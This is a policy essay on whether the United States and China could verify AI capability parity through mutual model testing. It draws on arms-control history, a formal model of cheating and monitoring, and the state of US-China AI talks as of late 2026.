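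Telemetry is useful because it records the causes of a missile's performance as well as the result. Suppose an engine produces 200,000 newtons of thrust and the missile's sensors record an acceleration of 20 metres per second squared. The missile then has a mass of 10 tonnes. If the empty stage has a mass of six tonnes, the load is four tonnes. An owner could fly a light load to make the missile look weak, but the other side would see that the engine had thrust to spare.

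Spare thrust can reveal that a missile failed on purpose, but a model's answers contain no equivalent evidence. The treaty also didn't have to deal with copying, because a state that has recordings of a rival's missile still needs the factories, alloys and guidance systems to build one. A model's answers, however, can help train another model. Armed forces also have to fly a new missile in view of foreign radar before they can rely on it, while a developer can test a new model in a locked building.

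### How access exposes weakness

Both agreements came after decades of failure. In early 1963, according to an article on the security website War on the Rocks, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

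Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that most arms control fails because inspectors would see things that could help an enemy. They find the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. A workable agreement therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain more by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the agreement.

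Their model shows how much monitoring is enough. Leaving out their discount on later payoffs, a state will not cheat secretly if:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ(W − V) − k

In each period, a secret project has a chance λ of succeeding, and monitors have a chance τ of catching one that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit the agreement creates, all of which can be used to reward compliance. W − V is how much better off the cheat would be after succeeding than after being caught, and k is the cost of the project. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

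Suppose λ is 20%, S is 10, k is 1 and the prize W − V is 30. The right side is then 5, and monitors need to catch at least 37.5% of unfinished projects. If the prize rises by half, to 45, they need to catch 75%. So the more decisive each government thinks a lead in AI would be, the more access it will demand before it signs.

The other state can also safely give only so much access. If testing requires more than that, no agreement is possible, even when both sides would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman cite Iraq, which obstructed the most intrusive inspections in the 1990s. They say Iraq obstructed them because it expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Rivals should therefore be slow to treat a refusal to submit a model as proof of a hidden one.

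How much access a state can safely allow depends on what other secrets are kept close to the thing being inspected. This makes frontier models difficult to inspect safely, because the same model may serve office workers, hackers and military planners. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. Among AI models, only public ones can be monitored this way.

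The secure enclaves described earlier are meant to release only a score. War on the Rocks calls this property filterability and says it is unproven against a state. The article also points out that small pieces of information add up. A series of signed records could show how often a laboratory runs its experiments, and a rival could keep them and analyse them years later with better AI. Regular parity tests would have the same problem, because the dates on which a state submitted new models would show how fast it was working.

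### The leader's reasons and the laggard's

A state that is ahead has more to lose from mutual testing and less to gain. American testers can already download the best Chinese open-weight models, so they would learn something new only about models that China has not released. In return, Chinese testers would learn how strong the best American models are, and might collect answers useful for training Chinese models.

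A leader who expects a lasting and decisive advantage has no reason to give warning of it, according to a War on the Rocks article on monitoring training runs. The point applies equally to model tests. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent seems to think that a lead allows the US to hold talks. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) quotes him as saying in May that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" on AI "because we are in the lead".

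The leading state's best reason to accept testing is that it might be wrong about being ahead. In June, Bessent said the main danger was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). A government that fears this might give up some secrecy to make sure its rival isn't ahead.

A test gives the state that is behind a close look at the leader's models, but it also shows the leader where that state is weak. If China's best model could not spot a certain kind of intrusion, American testers would know which attacks China's defenders were likely to miss. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar fear in Britain between the world wars, when the government resisted inspections that might reveal gaps in its armed forces. Chinese officials could find support for that fear in the American and Asian press. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security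 interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former US officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities.

A state that is behind also has to consider how the agreement would affect it after the test. Lim and Kok (2026) write in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. It might accept a test that confirmed it had caught up, but not one that kept it a few months behind.

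Mutual testing is most likely when the two states are close in capability and neither is sure who is ahead, because both fear a surprise and neither has a large lead to protect. The test also has to be most precise when the states are close, since a small error could change which one appears to be ahead.

### Would a published gap calm the two sides?

The best argument that they would is that each government now has to plan for the worst estimate it finds believable. Outside estimates of China's lag run from about three to 12 months. A cautious American official would assume three, and a cautious Chinese official would assume 12. If a joint test found seven months, give or take one, both would learn that they were safer than they had feared. Bessent has made a version of this case. Sedensky (*Bessent*, 2026) quotes him in September on the importance of "moving from opaque to more transparency"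 between the two leading AI powers.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s supports this argument. American politicians believed the Soviet Union was building far more long-range missiles than the United States, and pressed for more American ones. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had very few.

The events that followed are also the best argument against revealing a gap. In October 1961 a senior Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that American nuclear forces were superior. Khrushchev already knew he was behind, but the speech revealed it to his allies and enemies. The following year he sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to offset the American advantage. Publishing an AI gap could similarly humiliate a government that had worried about it privately, and make it feel it had to catch up. It would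 also show that government's engineers which skills to work on.

The leading state might not relax either. According to Sedensky, President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up. A small gap would strengthen that argument, and he could present a large one as a lead worth keeping.

Publishing the gap alone is more likely to spur the trailing state than to calm it. Rough estimates of the gap have been public for more than a year, and the race has continued. A jointly measured gap would be harder to dismiss as propaganda, but it would give the trailing state no reason to stay behind unless the agreement offered something in return, such as access to chips. The two governments could instead keep the result to themselves. Their planners would still get the reassurance, and neither leader would have to answer for the number in public. But other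 countries couldn't check the finding, and either government could leak it when doing so suited its interests.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to test each other's models. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes each government's account of the meeting. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both accounts, the governments promised another exchange in or by November and a channel for reporting incidents, but the passages on AI do not mention testing.

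On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each country would explain how it tests its own models but would not have to reveal any scores.

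Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's state news agency gave a broader version, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). None of these accounts reports any further announcement from Bessent about testing.

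| Step | Status in late November 2026 | What it would reveal about parity |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on risks and benefits | Agreed, in both governments' texts | Very little |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed, in both governments' texts | Only what goes wrong |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent, but not in writing | Nothing |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected, according to Bessent | How each side measures its own models |
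| Tests of each other's models | Not agreed | How the models compare |

Relations over chips and models have meanwhile worsened. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Lim and Kok report that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were among the six, and that China called the charge groundless. Bessent told a House committee that distillation was "a polite scientific word for steal", according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*.

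Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. China threatened countermeasures.

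Ordinary access to models is also limited. OpenAI cut off developers in China in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. China blocks ChatGPT and requires companies to register AI services before offering them to the public. A Chinese testing team would need an exemption from the American companies' rules. It would also be asking for a large number of answers from the best American models, which is what the US agencies accuse Chinese firms of taking.

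### Who could run a first test?

The obvious candidates are the national institutes that already test models, but each belongs to a government. CAISI, the most experienced American tester of Chinese models, is part of the Commerce Department, which decides which chips China may buy. A Chinese company that gave CAISI a secret model would be showing that department its progress. China has no close equivalent to CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, presents itself as the counterpart of foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks.

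A third country could host the tests. Singapore's institute has already run private questions on a Google model inside an enclave, and has taken part in joint exercises with other governments. Alternatively, the two states could create a shared body. War on the Rocks describes a jointly governed secretariat that would receive narrowly defined records of chip use and ask for access when something looks wrong. A similar body could run the tests, though it would take years to set up and both states would try to influence its staff.

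Any of these would need help from the companies that hold the models. Lim and Kok write that the proposed alert system lacks private-sector involvement. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes to remedy this with a coordinating group and subgroups for technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists. Technical officials could compare test methods there without waiting for presidents to meet.

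Governments have tested models jointly, but mainly with other friendly governments. An international network of AI safety institutes began work in November 2024 with ten founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In its first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that small differences in method could change the results. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin. China and the United States could easily repeat such an exercise with Llama, since its weights are public. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the 1988 experiment.

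In the summer of 2025, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, as rival states would have to do. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of use, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. So rivals can keep allowing tests during a dispute about other uses. But the two companies operate under the same courts, neither gave the other its weights, and they were testing behaviour such as deception and compliance with harmful requests, not which company was ahead.

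Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes a less ambitious form of cooperation called "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic. Exchanging testing practices would fit that label, since each country would still test its own models.

In a Safe AI Forum paper of 24 November 2026, Shih and other Chinese and Western researchers discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust. They stress that some tools are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. Joint work on tools would suit the present state of relations better than mutual testing, because engineers from both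 sides could build an enclave together, put a public model inside it and attack it.

Bessent's exchange of practices could also help measure parity if the two sides shared harness code, token budgets and scoring rules. Each could then run the other's tests on models that both can download, and they could argue about actual scores. General descriptions of each country's procedures would reveal little. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
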